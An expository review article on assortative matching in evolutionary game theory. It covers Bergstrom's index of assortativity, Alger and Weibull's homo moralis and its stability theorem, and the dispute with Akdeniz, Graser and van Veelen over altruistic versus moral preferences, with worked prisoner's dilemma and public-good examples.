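# Assortative matching in games: how preferences explain why people choose similar partners

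## Games, preferences and the measurement of sorting

Assortative matching is a pattern in which individuals meet their own type more often than they would by chance. For example, people deal disproportionately with relatives and with others who share their language, religion or profession. Game theorists study the pattern because a player's success depends on what the other party does, so who meets whom helps determine which behaviour succeeds. Their usual benchmark is uniform random matching, in which a person's type has no effect on whom they meet. A type can be a fixed way of behaving, such as always cooperating, or a set of preferences from which behaviour follows.

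Biologists began studying assortative matching to explain altruism among relatives, and economists to explain where human preferences come from. Both rely heavily on one small game.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
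|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 5 | S = 2 |
| Defect | T = 7 | P = 3 |

T is the temptation to defect, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection and S is the sucker's payoff. The numbers come from Alger and Weibull (2013), who use them in *Homo Moralis* to illustrate their own theory.

A player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, getting 7 instead of 5 against a cooperator and 3 instead of 2 against a defector. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices in which neither player would prefer to change their own choice, given the other's. If both players care only about their own payoffs in the table, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of this game. Each player then earns 3, although both would have earned 5 if they had cooperated.

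The numbers in the table are material payoffs, the objective gains (money, food, offspring) that determine which types spread. A player's preference is the ranking of outcomes that guides their choice, and it can differ from the ranking by their own material payoff. For example, someone who values their partner's payoff exactly as much as their own ranks outcomes by the sum. Mutual cooperation is worth 10 to this person, one-sided defection 9 in either direction, and mutual defection 6. Facing a cooperator, they compare 10 with 9 and cooperate. Facing a defector, they compare 9 with 6 and cooperate again. Mutual cooperation is therefore a Nash equilibrium between two such people, given their preferences. But an altruist who meets a defector still receives a material payoff of 2, even if they are content with the outcome.

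### How preferences can evolve

If generous people collect 2 while defectors collect 7, it is hard to see why any generous people are left. For a long time, neither economics nor evolutionary game theory was set up to answer this. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* (Alger, 2023) describes how economists took the distribution of preferences in a population as fixed, while evolutionary game theorists did without preferences and treated each individual as programmed to play a certain strategy. In 1992, the economists Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari combined the two in what they called the indirect evolutionary approach.

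The approach has three steps:

1. Preferences guide behaviour. Each player does what is best by their own lights, given what they expect of the other.
2. Behaviour yields material payoffs. The analyst solves the game for the players' actual preferences and then, as Güth and Peleg describe the procedure, inserts the solution into the material payoff function.
3. Payoffs decide which preferences spread. Types with higher material payoffs become more common, and the loop starts again with a new mix of preferences.

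Nobody in this account aims at evolutionary success. Güth and Kliemt (1998), in *The Indirect Evolutionary Approach*, stress that success depends on choices people make for other reasons. Preferences don't have to be inherited genetically, since children also pick up values from parents and peers.

*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) models the loop with a simple game. One player divides a resource of size 2, either equally or by keeping all but a small amount ε. The other player accepts, or rejects and leaves both with nothing. Some people are vengeful and enjoy rejecting an insulting offer. The enjoyment adds nothing to their material payoff, and they lose ε with each rejection, but they can still spread in a small population. Everyone plays everyone else but not themselves, so a vengeful person faces one fewer vengeful responder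 when dividing than the others do. With fewer than 2/ε people (fewer than 20 if ε is 0.1), this advantage outweighs the losses from rejecting, and vengeful types multiply until everyone does better by offering an equal split.

How well a preference serves its owner depends heavily on whether other players can see it. Güth and Yaari assumed that they can; Huck and Oechssler thought this unrealistic in most cases, because everyone would have a reason to pretend to be vengeful. In an example from Alger, two people fish the same lake, and the effort of each lowers the return to the other. If both maximise their own payoff, each puts in an effort of 4 and gets a payoff of 16. If one of them is instead spiteful, and counts half of the other's payoff as a loss, that person fishes harder (about 4.52). The other sees that they are spiteful and cuts back (to about 3.87), which leaves the spiteful person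 with slightly more than 16. Spite helps here because the other can see that it commits its owner to fishing hard. If preferences are hidden, the other cannot react to the spite, and the advantage disappears.

Models that take this approach usually assume that players reach a Nash equilibrium of the game defined by their preferences. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* objects that this assumption restricts players' strategies somewhat artificially, and that concern for others may no longer be selected once the restriction is removed. To address this, the paper counts a strategy's complexity as a cost.

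Alger and Weibull (2019), in *Evolutionary Models of Preference Formation*, conclude from the literature that plain self-interest prevails only when preferences are private information and the population is large and well mixed. Under assortative matching, the population is not well mixed.

### Which types last

The standard test for whether a type can last is evolutionary stability, which John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973 for strategies under uniform random matching. A type is evolutionarily stable if, when common, it earns more than any rare newcomer that behaves differently. The condition covers only newcomers that behave differently because one that behaves like everyone else earns the same as everyone else, even if its preferences differ.

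If 1 person in 100 is a hard-wired cooperator, the rest always defect, and they meet at random, cooperators average 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.03 and defectors average 0.01 × 7 + 0.99 × 3 = 3.04. If there is instead 1 defector among 99 cooperators, the defector averages 6.96 and the cooperators 4.97. So defection is stable under random matching and cooperation is not. Bergstrom (2002), in *Evolution of Social Behavior*, proves this for groups of any size, in a model where groups form at random, reproduce according to their founders' payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma, and then disperse. If both types are equally likely to end up with each mix of companions, and a defector does better than a cooperator with every mix, then defectors do better on average. Within that model, cooperation can survive only if the game is not a prisoner's dilemma or if the matching is assortative.

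### Bergstrom's algebra

How assortative does the matching have to be? Bergstrom (2001), in *The Algebra of Assortative Encounters and the Evolution of Cooperation*, worked this out for players hard-wired to cooperate or defect. Let x be the share of cooperators in the population. Let p be the chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator, and q the chance that a defector meets a cooperator. The index of assortativity, σ, is the difference:

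σ = p − q

The two chances cannot vary independently. Every mixed pair contains one cooperator and one defector, so the number of cooperators who meet defectors must equal the number of defectors who meet cooperators:

x(1 − p) = (1 − x)q

This is the balancing condition. Put q + σ in place of p, solve for q, and both chances follow from x and σ alone:

q = x(1 − σ)

p = σ + x(1 − σ)

The formula for p works as if a fraction σ of the population were certain to meet their own type while everyone else met at random. For pairs, if σ is the same at every mix of types, the index also equals the correlation between partners that the geneticist Sewall Wright used in 1921 to measure assortative mating.

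Now let half the population cooperate.

| σ | Chance that a cooperator meets a cooperator | Chance that a defector meets a cooperator | Cooperators' average payoff | Defectors' average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 3 |

In the middle row, if there are 500 cooperators and 500 defectors, 375 cooperators meet other cooperators, 375 defectors meet other defectors, and the remaining 125 of each type meet each other. A defector still earns more than a cooperator would against any given partner, but cooperators earn more on average because they meet cooperators more often than defectors do.

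An even split is a generous starting point, though. A new type begins rare, and a rare cooperator cannot count on running into other cooperators by luck. With x close to zero, p is close to σ, so the cooperator earns 5σ + 2(1 − σ) on average. The defectors around it almost always meet each other and earn 3. Cooperators can therefore invade only if

5σ + 2(1 − σ) > 3

which means that σ must exceed 1/3.

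Matching between relatives illustrates what that requires. Suppose each child copies the behaviour of one randomly chosen parent, and parents do not pair up by type. Two full siblings then copy the same parent half the time, so σ is 1/2. It is 1/4 for half-siblings and 1/8 for first cousins. In this game, a rare cooperative type could spread if its carriers played with full siblings, but not if they played with half-siblings or cousins.

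Cooperators need less sorting to enter a population of defectors than to take it over. When a share x of the population cooperates, cooperators earn more than defectors if 3σ − 1 exceeds x(1 − σ). This condition is harder to meet as x grows, because a player who cooperates gives up 1 against a defector but 2 against a cooperator. For σ between 1/3 and 1/2, the population settles at a mixture. At σ = 0.4, a third of the people cooperate. From σ = 1/2 upwards, cooperators earn more at every mixture and displace the defectors entirely. In the simpler games that biologists often use, cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, so cooperators earn more whenever σb exceeds c, whatever the mixture. If σ is read as the degree of kinship, this is the rule that the biologist William Hamilton proposed in 1964 for sacrifices among relatives.

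The 1/3 threshold applies to players who either always cooperate or never do. Using the same four payoffs, Alger and Weibull find that pure defection is stable only up to σ = 1/4, because they also allow players to cooperate with some probability. When two newcomers who cooperate only occasionally meet and one of them cooperates, the pair collects 7 + 2 = 9, against 6 if both defect. Full mutual cooperation would add only 1 more. Because the first occasional acts of cooperation bring the largest joint gain, newcomers can benefit from them at a weaker degree of sorting than full cooperation would require.

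σ can vary with the mix of types. When it does, Alger and Weibull define the index as the limit of σ as newcomers become rare, because that case determines stability. σ cannot be negative in the very large populations they model, but it can be in small ones. In Huck and Oechssler's model, for example, sorting is slightly negative because each vengeful responder meets one fewer vengeful responder than everyone else does.

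### Where the sorting comes from

The algebra takes σ as given, but very different processes can produce it. *Positive negative selective assortment*, a paper on the evolution of cooperation, separates structural assortment, which depends on who happens to be nearby, from selective assortment, in which players look over several potential partners and pick one. Bergstrom (2012), in *Models of Assortative Matching*, likewise contrasts the model behind Wright's index with one in which people meet at random but are more likely to pair up when they meet someone of their own type.

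When people choose their partners, they have preferences about whom to play with as well as about the outcomes of the game. Preferences about partners can be vertical or horizontal. A preference is vertical if everyone ranks partners the same way. The payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma are enough to create a vertical preference for cooperative partners, because a cooperator earns 5 with another cooperator and 2 with a defector, while a defector earns 7 with a cooperator and 3 with another defector. A preference is horizontal if it depends on the chooser's own traits, as when people want a partner of their own religion or temperament.

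Either kind of preference can produce a population of like pairs. If everyone prefers cooperators, types are visible and a match needs the consent of both sides, cooperators will reject defectors, who will then pair with each other. The result is a stable matching, an arrangement in which no two individuals would both rather be with each other than with their present partners. If everyone instead prefers their own kind, the same pairs form. An observer who recorded only the pairs would find σ = 1 in both cases and could not tell whether the defectors wanted each other as partners or would have preferred cooperators.

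Theories differ on whether matching explains preferences or preferences explain matching. Alger and Weibull take the matching process as given and derive the preferences that survive under it, a mixture of self-interest and morality in which the weight on morality equals σ. A rival account starts from vertical preferences, where everyone wants the same good partners, and the good partners accept only one another. Other theorists emphasize exit, arguing that people leave bad partners, so pairs of cooperators last while other pairs break up. Some hold that people want partners of their own kind and so choose similarity directly.

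## Alger and Weibull: matching is given and preferences adapt

Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull study people who cannot choose their partners or see what those partners want. The matching process, which no one controls, may pair like with like more often than chance would. Alger and Weibull work out which preferences last in such a population, and why the weight on morality comes to equal the index of assortativity, σ, which is zero when matching is random.

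### Random matching as the benchmark

In a population of selfish people who are randomly matched to play the prisoner's dilemma from the running example, everyone defects and earns 3. A few conformists, who like to do whatever their partner does, then join them.

If preferences are visible, a conformist who meets a selfish person expects defection, defects as well, and earns 3 like everyone else. Two conformists who meet can both cooperate, since each is happy to match the other, and earn 5 each. So conformists do better on average and spread. Selfish people cannot then replace them, because conformists defect against selfish people.

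If preferences are hidden, conformists cannot tell whether they are matched with another conformist. Almost everyone they meet is selfish, so they always defect and gain nothing, and selfishness survives.

Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya proved general versions of both results in 2007, for games with a finite number of actions. When preferences are visible, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other strategy would earn two people more if both played it. When preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in material payoffs, so people behave as if they were selfish.

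Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, reached a similar conclusion about hidden preferences with a different model. In their model, selfish preferences withstand small disturbances in essentially any standard environment, and in many environments they prevail from any starting mix of preferences. This requires the population to split into many groups to play. In a small population, a person can get ahead by hurting everyone else, which is how Huck and Oechssler's vengeful types spread.

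*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026), in its review of this literature, describes selfishness as only "weakly favored" when matching is random and types are hidden, since types that behave the same way get the same payoff.

The efficiency result for visible preferences also needs a wide range of possible preferences. Alger reviews models in which people can differ only in the weight they put on their partner's payoff. In the fishing example, where two people share a lake, the stable weight is −0.2, a mild form of spite. Each person then fishes with an effort of about 4.17 and earns about 15.6, less than the 16 that two selfish people would earn.

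### The model

Alger and Weibull keep preferences hidden but drop random matching. Members of a very large population meet in pairs to play a symmetric game, in which both players have the same options and face the same payoffs. π(x, y) is the material payoff of a person who plays x against a partner who plays y. A strategy can be a probability, such as a two-thirds chance of cooperating. Games with unequal roles, such as buyer and seller, also fit if each person is equally likely to have either role.

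A person's type is a utility function over the two strategies. The model allows any continuous function, so a person may be selfish, altruistic, spiteful, averse to inequality or committed to one way of playing.

Nearly everyone is of one type, the residents, and the rest are newcomers of another type. As the newcomers become rare, a resident almost always meets another resident. A newcomer meets another newcomer with probability σ and a resident with probability 1 − σ.

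People know these odds but not the type of the partner in front of them. Alger and Weibull assume that play reaches a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which each type maximizes its own utility, given how often it meets each type and what each type does. To count as stable, a type must outearn rare newcomers in every such equilibrium, not just some.

One family of utility functions turns out to matter:

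u(x, y) = (1 − κ)π(x, y) + κπ(x, x)

Alger and Weibull call a person with this utility function *homo moralis*. The person's degree of morality is κ, which lies between 0 and 1. The first term is the payoff the person expects given what the partner does. The second is the payoff the person would get if the partner used the same strategy. At κ = 0 the person is a selfish *homo oeconomicus*. At κ = 1 the person is a *homo kantiensis*, who ignores what the partner will do and picks the strategy that would be best if both used it. The name refers to Immanuel Kant's rule that people should act only on principles they could want everybody to follow.

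Alger and Weibull (2016) stress in *Evolution and Kantian morality* that a *homo moralis* has correct expectations about others but still judges an action partly by what would happen if others did the same. Such a person does not believe that their own choice will change their partner's.

Someone with these preferences can be more willing to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator, the reverse of someone who returns favours. Suppose that κ is 1/2 and the person must choose between cooperating for certain and defecting for certain. Against a known defector, cooperating is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 5 = 3.5 to them and defecting is worth 3, so they cooperate. Against a known cooperator, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting is worth ½ × 7 + ½ × 3 = 5, so they are indifferent. The moral term is the same in both cases, but cooperating lowers their own payoff by 1 against a defector and by 2 against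 a cooperator.

### Why the stable degree of morality equals σ

The main theorem concerns the *homo moralis* whose κ equals σ. Alger and Weibull name this person *homo hamiltonensis*, after William Hamilton, whose rule for sacrifices among relatives has the same structure.

The proof compares two quantities. Suppose that all residents play x*. They meet each other almost all the time, so they earn π(x*, x*). A rare newcomer who plays some other strategy z meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another newcomer with probability σ, and earns on average

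(1 − σ)π(z, x*) + σπ(z, z)

This is the utility function of *homo moralis* with κ = σ, evaluated at z. Residents with that utility function already play x*, the strategy that maximizes it. A newcomer who also plays x* earns the same as the residents. If x* is the only maximizer, a newcomer who plays anything else earns strictly less. Because that difference is strict, it persists when newcomers are few but not vanishingly rare.

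The same comparison shows why other populations are vulnerable. If the residents play a strategy that *homo hamiltonensis* would not play in their place, then some strategy z makes the expression larger than the residents' own payoff. Since any utility function can appear, a type committed to z will eventually appear, earn more than the residents, and spread.

Alger and Weibull say that *homo hamiltonensis* "preempts mutants". The residents already behave as a successful invader would, so an invader gains nothing by being different. This behavior need not be what is best for the residents themselves, which is why Alger and Weibull distinguish their result from group selection.

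For the theorem to establish that *homo hamiltonensis* is stable, that type must have a single best reply to each strategy it plays as a resident. For it to establish that another type is unstable, that other type must have only one way of playing when everyone is of that type. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* gives a counterexample to the theorem as published and a way to repair the theorem.

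People who choose by reasoning from these preferences behave as hard-wired players would. Under the theorem's conditions, the strategies that *homo hamiltonensis* plays are the evolutionarily stable strategies of the same game at the same σ. An example is the hawk-dove game, which Maynard Smith and Price used to introduce evolutionary stability. Two animals contest a prize worth v, and the loser of a fight suffers harm c, which is greater than v. Under random matching, the stable probability of fighting is v/c. With moral players, it is v/c multiplied by (1 − κ)/(1 + κ). If v is half of c, selfish players fight half the time, players with κ = 1/2 fight one time in six, and players with κ = 1 never fight.

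### Moral players in the prisoner's dilemma

Let x be the probability that a person cooperates and y the probability that the partner does. With payoffs 7, 5, 3 and 2, the material payoff works out as

π(x, y) = 3 − x + 4y − xy

Cooperating slightly more often changes a person's own payoff at the rate −(1 + y). If the partner did likewise, the payoff would change at the rate 3 − 2x. A *homo moralis* weighs the first rate by 1 − κ and the second by κ, and stops where the two balance. When both players are of this type, y equals x, and solving for x gives

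x = (4κ − 1)/(1 + κ)

When κ is below 1/4, the formula gives a negative number, so the person always defects. When κ is 2/3 or more, it gives at least 1, so the person always cooperates.

| Degree of morality κ | Probability of cooperating | Material payoff when everyone is like this |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/4 | 0 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 1/4 | 3.69 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 4.56 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 1 | 5 |

When σ is 1/2, the stable κ is also 1/2, and residents cooperate two-thirds of the time, earning 4.56 on average. A newcomer who always cooperates averages 4 against residents and 5 against other newcomers, or 4.5 overall. A newcomer who always defects averages 5.67 against residents but only 3 against other newcomers, or 4.33 overall. Both newcomers earn less than the residents.

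If the residents always cooperated, they would each earn 5, but at σ = 1/2 newcomers could invade. A newcomer who cooperates half the time averages 6 against full cooperators and 4.25 against other newcomers, or 5.125 overall. Full cooperation is safe from invasion only when σ is at least 2/3, whereas 1/2 is enough among Bergstrom's hard-wired players.

A little sorting, by contrast, has no effect in this game. A selfish person and a *homo moralis* with κ below 1/4 both always defect, so neither can displace the other. Alger and Weibull's claim that selection works against selfishness under assortative matching therefore applies to games where a small degree of morality changes what people do, as it often does when choices are finely graded. When a person's payoff does not depend on anyone else's choice, selfish people do well at any σ, because the right choice is the one with the highest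 payoff.

### Contributing and giving

A public good is one of the games in which every bit of morality counts. Two people contribute x and y to something both of them enjoy. Each gets a benefit B(x + y), which grows more slowly as the total rises, and pays a cost C(x) for their own contribution. If both have degree of morality κ, they contribute the same amount, and it satisfies

C′(x) = (1 + κ)B′(2x)

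The left side is the cost of contributing slightly more, and B′(2x) is the extra benefit that one person gets from it. A selfish person (κ = 0) sets the cost equal to their own benefit alone. At κ = 1, each person counts the benefit twice, as a planner who cared about both people would. Between these values, each person acts as if they counted their own benefit in full and a fraction κ of the other's.

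For example, let B(s) = 12s − s²/2 for a total contribution s, and let C(x) = 2x². Two selfish people contribute 2 each and earn 32 each. At κ = 1/2 they contribute about 2.57 and earn about 35.3. At κ = 1 they contribute 3 and earn 36, the most that two equal contributors can get. In this example, any positive σ, even 0.05, makes selfishness unstable.

Alger and Weibull also apply the theory to gifts. Chance makes one of two people rich and the other poor, and the rich one may give the other some wealth. Each extra unit of wealth brings less benefit than the last, so a unit is worth more to the poor person. Suppose the rich person has 9, the poor one has 3, and the benefit of wealth is its logarithm. A *homo moralis* then gives nothing if κ is 1/3 or less, gives 1 at κ = 1/2, and gives 3 at κ = 1, which leaves both with 6. Each person could have been in either position, so a rule of giving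 works as insurance among people who follow it. The giver may also feel a concern for fairness, but Alger and Weibull do not trace the gift to it.

When one of two moral people proposes how to split a sum and the other can refuse, the theory usually allows many divisions in equilibrium. The equal split is the sole possibility only when κ = 1.

### Groups of more than two

The 2013 theorem left open how morality would work in larger groups, because its formula has two natural extensions. Under the first, a moral person in a group of ten would weigh their own payoff against the payoff they would get if all nine others acted as they do. Under the second, they would also consider what would happen if only some of the others did.

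Alger and Weibull found in 2016 that the second version is the stable one. Their assortativity profile lists the probabilities that a rare newcomer's group contains no other newcomers, one other, two others, and so on. The stable *homo moralis* imagines none, one, two or more of the others copying its strategy, and weights each case by its probability in the profile. Selfishness is stable only if a rare newcomer never shares a group with another newcomer, or if moral people would behave the same way as selfish ones.

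In the simplest case, the types of a newcomer's companions are independent of one another. The stable person then acts as if each of the other members would independently switch to their strategy with probability σ. Researchers now use this form in applied work. For example, *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) models a moral consumer who imagines that each of the other consumers copies their choice with probability κ.

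To see the difference between the two extensions, suppose that three neighbours can repair a bridge if at least two of them help, and that σ is 1/2. One neighbour expects the other two to stay at home. In the stable version, there is a 3/4 chance that at least one of them would copy a decision to help, so the neighbour gives the repaired bridge a weight of 3/4. Someone who considered only "nobody copies me" and "everybody copies me", with equal weight, would give it 1/2.

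Alger and Weibull took up larger groups partly to find out whether morality is viable only in small ones. It is not. For a public good in a group of n people, with independent companions, their general condition becomes

C′(x) = [1 + (n − 1)σ]B′(nx)

In a group of eleven with σ = 0.2, each person contributes as if they counted the benefit to themselves and two others. A selfish person would count only their own benefit, and a planner would count the benefit to all eleven.

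### Kinship, groups and location

Sorting can occur even if nobody chooses similar partners. Alger and Weibull (2015), in *Evolution leads to Kantian morality*, explain how a type that makes up a millionth of the population can meet itself far more often than one time in a million. People deal mostly with those who are near them in space, culture, language or social position, and they also pass on their values mostly to those who are near them. Both tendencies are needed, because together they mean that a new value starts out concentrated among people who already deal with one another.

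In the simplest case, where siblings play each other, σ has the values already worked out for hard-wired players, 1/2 for full siblings and 1/4 for half-siblings. These values hold whether preferences are passed on through genes or upbringing. In the running game, full siblings would cooperate two-thirds of the time, and half-siblings would always defect.

Alger and Weibull model unrelated people as a population of many groups, such as towns, professions or congregations, with n members each. An event in one group gives μ of its members new values. The matching process then picks a person and a partner for them without regard to anyone's values. The partner comes from the same group with probability p.

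A person with the new values must belong to the affected group. Their partner comes from that group with probability p, and of the n − 1 possible partners there, μ − 1 share the new values. Hence

σ = p(μ − 1)/(n − 1)

Alger and Weibull give the example of a business school whose graduating classes have 100 students. Half of all business partnerships form between classmates, and a new ethics course changes the values of 40 students in a class. Then σ is ½ × 39/99, or about 0.2. In the public-good example above, this would raise contributions from 2 to about 2.25. In the prisoner's dilemma it would have no effect, because 0.2 is below the threshold of 1/4. The course would have to reach at least 51 of the 100 students before its graduates began to cooperate.

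In this model, σ is positive only if more than one person adopts the new values and the chance of meeting someone from one's own group does not vanish as the number of groups grows. The model also assumes that new values arise in one group at a time. If a national broadcast instead converted two students in every class, knowing that a person had the new values would not help identify their class, and classmates would share those values hardly more often than strangers.

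Location can also influence preferences in ways that the matching odds do not capture. In *Evolutionary Foundations of Morality and Other-regard*, Alger (2024) describes a later model, built with Weibull and the biologist Laurent Lehmann, that tracks births, deaths and migration between small groups. When each group has 10 adults and none survive into the next generation, the chance that a neighbour of someone with a rare type shares that type is about 0.30 if a tenth of the young migrate, and 0.03 if half do. But people who stay near their kin also compete with them for the same places, so one person's gain can be a neighbour's loss. The stable preferences in this model combine self-interest, the moral concern and a third element, which is spite when local competition dominates and can be altruism when groups often go to war and everyone depends on their neighbours' strength.

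### Morality within groups and none between them

So far, people in the group model have not known which group a partner came from. In real life they can often tell from an accent, a uniform or a surname. Alger and Weibull therefore let people recognise each other's group but not each other's values, and apply the theorem separately to each kind of meeting.

When two people from different groups meet, σ is zero, because new values exist in only one group and a person who holds them always faces a partner who does not. When two people from the same group meet, the chance that a person with the new values has a partner who shares them is (μ − 1)/(n − 1). The stable type is selfish towards outsiders and moral towards members of its own group.

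In the business-school example, σ among classmates is 39/99, or about 0.39. In the prisoner's dilemma, classmates would cooperate about 41% of the time and earn an average of 4.07, while partners from different classes would always defect and earn 3. This cooperation depends on people being able to recognise their classmates. If they could not, σ would be 0.2 and everyone would always defect.

Alger and Weibull expect the same pattern for language, ethnicity, nationality, religion, place of residence and profession, though they acknowledge that these applications may be controversial. The pattern comes entirely from where new values first appear and who is likely to meet whom, so it doesn't require people to like their own group or dislike others.

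The same reasoning implies that someone who deals with relatives at home and strangers in a market should be quite moral at home and close to selfish in the market. Societies should differ too, since geography, technology and social structure affect how strongly people sort. The stakes of the game don't affect the stable κ. A fine for defecting would change the payoffs and therefore what a *homo moralis* does, but it would not erode their morality as long as the matching process stayed the same.

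### No one chooses a partner

Alger and Weibull use sorting to explain preferences, and their assumptions exclude the reverse explanation. Their set-up leaves "no possibility for partner choice or mimicry", since the matching process is exogenous and preferences are private. They considered letting people pick partners, or quit one partner and find another, but set both aside as beyond the study's scope. Their conclusion lists partner choice as a possible extension. The 2015 paper also includes the statement "we assume away partner choice", and Alger's 2023 survey makes the same assumption.

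People in the model cannot choose their partners because the matching process is fixed. Hidden preferences alone would not stop them, since they could still see which school a stranger attended, and they could leave a partner who had just defected. In the business-school example, graduates earn 4.07 with classmates and 3 with others, so they have a good reason to seek out classmates. Doing so would raise p above one half, but p is fixed in the model.

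The evidence that Alger and Weibull cite for sorting raises the same difficulty. They point to sociological research showing that people tend to start businesses with others like themselves. But founders usually choose their partners, so preferences probably cause some of the sorting that the theory takes as given. Alger and Weibull also cite a study of American high school friendships by the economists Sergio Currarini, Matthew Jackson and Paolo Pin, which found that students preferred friends from their own group and were also disproportionately likely to meet them. Only the bias in meeting fits a model in which people don't choose their partners.

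How much this matters depends on whether the theorem still holds when sorting can respond to preferences. The economist Jonathan Newton later showed that *homo moralis* can become unstable when the degree of assortativity also evolves. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies people who form their own matches. The preferences that can prevail there combine self-interest with a concern for efficiency in a different way from *homo moralis*, and some include a bias towards one's own type.

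## Moral or altruistic preferences: which fit assortative matching?

Biologists usually read Hamilton's rule as an explanation of altruism. Alger and Weibull use similar algebra to conclude that assortative matching selects moral people instead, and they stress that moral people can behave very differently from altruists. Aslıhan Akdeniz, Christopher Graser and Matthijs van Veelen dispute this conclusion, arguing that altruists tend to do better when the two types behave differently.

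### Why the two types often act alike

An altruist who puts weight α on the partner's payoff has the utility function

v(x, y) = π(x, y) + απ(y, x)

Let π₁ be the rate at which a person's material payoff changes as they raise their own effort, and π₂ the rate at which it changes as their partner raises theirs. At a person's best choice, a small change in effort brings no gain. For *homo moralis* this means

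(1 − κ)π₁(x, y) + κ[π₁(x, x) + π₂(x, x)] = 0

and for the altruist

π₁(x, y) + απ₂(y, x) = 0

When both partners choose the same effort, the moral person's condition reduces to π₁ + κπ₂ = 0 and the altruist's to π₁ + απ₂ = 0, so the two are identical if α = κ. The moral person counts π₂ as the benefit they would get if their partner made the same extra effort, while the altruist counts it as the benefit their own extra effort gives their partner. These benefits are equal when the two people are in the same position.

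In the public-good example, two altruists with α = 1/2 therefore contribute about 2.57 each, the same as two moral people with κ = 1/2. In the running prisoner's dilemma example, altruists who play alike cooperate with probability (4α − 1)/(1 + α), which is the formula for *homo moralis* with α in place of κ. An observer therefore cannot tell from how often people cooperate in these games whether they are altruistic or moral.

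### Where they part

A point where small changes bring no gain may be a peak or a trough. For it to be a peak, the gain from extra effort must be falling. The condition for this is

π₁₁ + κ(2π₁₂ + π₂₂) < 0

for *homo moralis*, and

π₁₁ + απ₂₂ < 0

for the altruist. The difference is π₁₂, which measures how the partner's effort changes the return on one's own. It is positive when efforts are complements, as when two people carry a sofa, and negative when they are substitutes, as when either of two people could phone for help. It appears only in the moral person's condition because a moral person imagines both partners changing course together, while an altruist imagines changing course alone.

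With strong complements, altruists can keep using the worse of two options. *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II* (Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen, 2023) describes a game in which two people each pick an old or a new option. They earn 1 each if both pick the old option, c each if both pick the new one, and nothing if they differ. Let c be 3 and σ be 1/2. Altruists who all use the old option stay with it, since switching alone would leave both partners with nothing. A moral person with κ = 1/2 values the switch at ½ × 0 + ½ × 3 = 1.5, which is more than 1, and switches. Rare newcomers who use the new option also average 1.5, because half of them meet each other, so they can invade the altruists. Such an invasion is possible whenever σ exceeds 1/c. If everyone comes to use the new option, altruists will keep using it too.

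Altruists have the advantage when the partners' efforts are substitutes. Suppose that each partner's payoff is four times the larger of the two efforts minus the square of their own, so the smaller effort is wasted. Suppose also that a random draw determines which partner in each pair should work hard. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists*, the 2020 paper by Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen that opened the dispute, derives the following results for σ = 1/2.

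| Residents | Their two efforts | Residents' average payoff | Average payoff of rare newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral people, κ = 1/2 | 2 and 1 | 5.5 | Altruists earn 6.5 |
| Altruists, α = 1/2 | 3 and 0 | 7.5 | Moral people earn 6.5 |

Altruists can invade a population of moral people, but not vice versa. A moral person with the easy role still exerts an effort of 1, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and benefits nobody. They do so because they imagine their partner also exerting only that much, in which case 1 would be better than 0. An altruist in that role exerts no effort because they see that their partner is already doing the work.

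Altruists also do better if there is no signal and people pick their efforts at random. Moral residents spread their efforts evenly between 1 and 2 and earn 4.33 on average, while altruists spread theirs evenly between 0 and 3 and earn 5. A newcomer who chose efforts of 0.5 and 2.5 with equal probability would earn 4.75 among the moral residents, so they could invade.

### The dispute over the theorem

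These examples seem to contradict Alger and Weibull's theorem, but the theorem as published covers neither randomised efforts nor pairs that divide the roles between them. *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* also presented a counterexample within its scope. Each person's payoff is

π(x, y) = a(x^β + y^β)^(1/β) − x²

where a = 2^(2 − 1/β). The larger β is, the more the output depends on the larger effort alone. With β = 4 and σ = 1/2, moral residents exert 1.5 and earn 3.75. The newcomers have two favourite efforts, 1.45 and 1.55, and choose between them by tossing a fair coin. Against residents they earn almost exactly 3.75. Against each other they earn slightly more, because their efforts often differ, and unequal efforts produce more in this game than equal ones with the same total. Their overall average is 3.75124. The advantage is tiny, but stability requires that newcomers have none.

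The authors called this a relatively minor failure and showed how to repair the theorem. Its proof relies on newcomers having concave utility functions, so they can't have two separate favourite efforts, but the theorem doesn't state that restriction. Adding the restriction to the theorem rules out the counterexample.

Another problem is that the theorem sets aside newcomers who behave like the residents when vanishingly rare but may behave differently once they are slightly less rare. In a game where only the smaller effort counts, *Homo Moralis and Regular Altruists* constructs a newcomer type that exerts effort 1 + ε when it makes up a share ε of the population, while the residents exert 1 + ε/2. The newcomers then earn ε²/4 more than the residents, however small ε is.

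In 2023 Akdeniz and colleagues changed their argument. They now accept that the theorem holds as stated, because its definition of equilibrium does not let anyone randomise over efforts, so a type is never tested against the coin-tossing newcomers. They object instead that a type only has to outearn rare newcomers in every equilibrium, so it passes automatically when no equilibrium exists.

The loophole matters in the same effort game. At σ = 1/2, with efforts of at least 1, two altruists can settle on a common effort of 1.5 only if β is below about 2.72, and two moral people only if it is below about 6.79. Between these values, moral residents have a settled way of playing but altruist newcomers do not, so the residents count as stable against them under the definition, without any comparison of payoffs. Above 6.79, both types count as stable without such a comparison.

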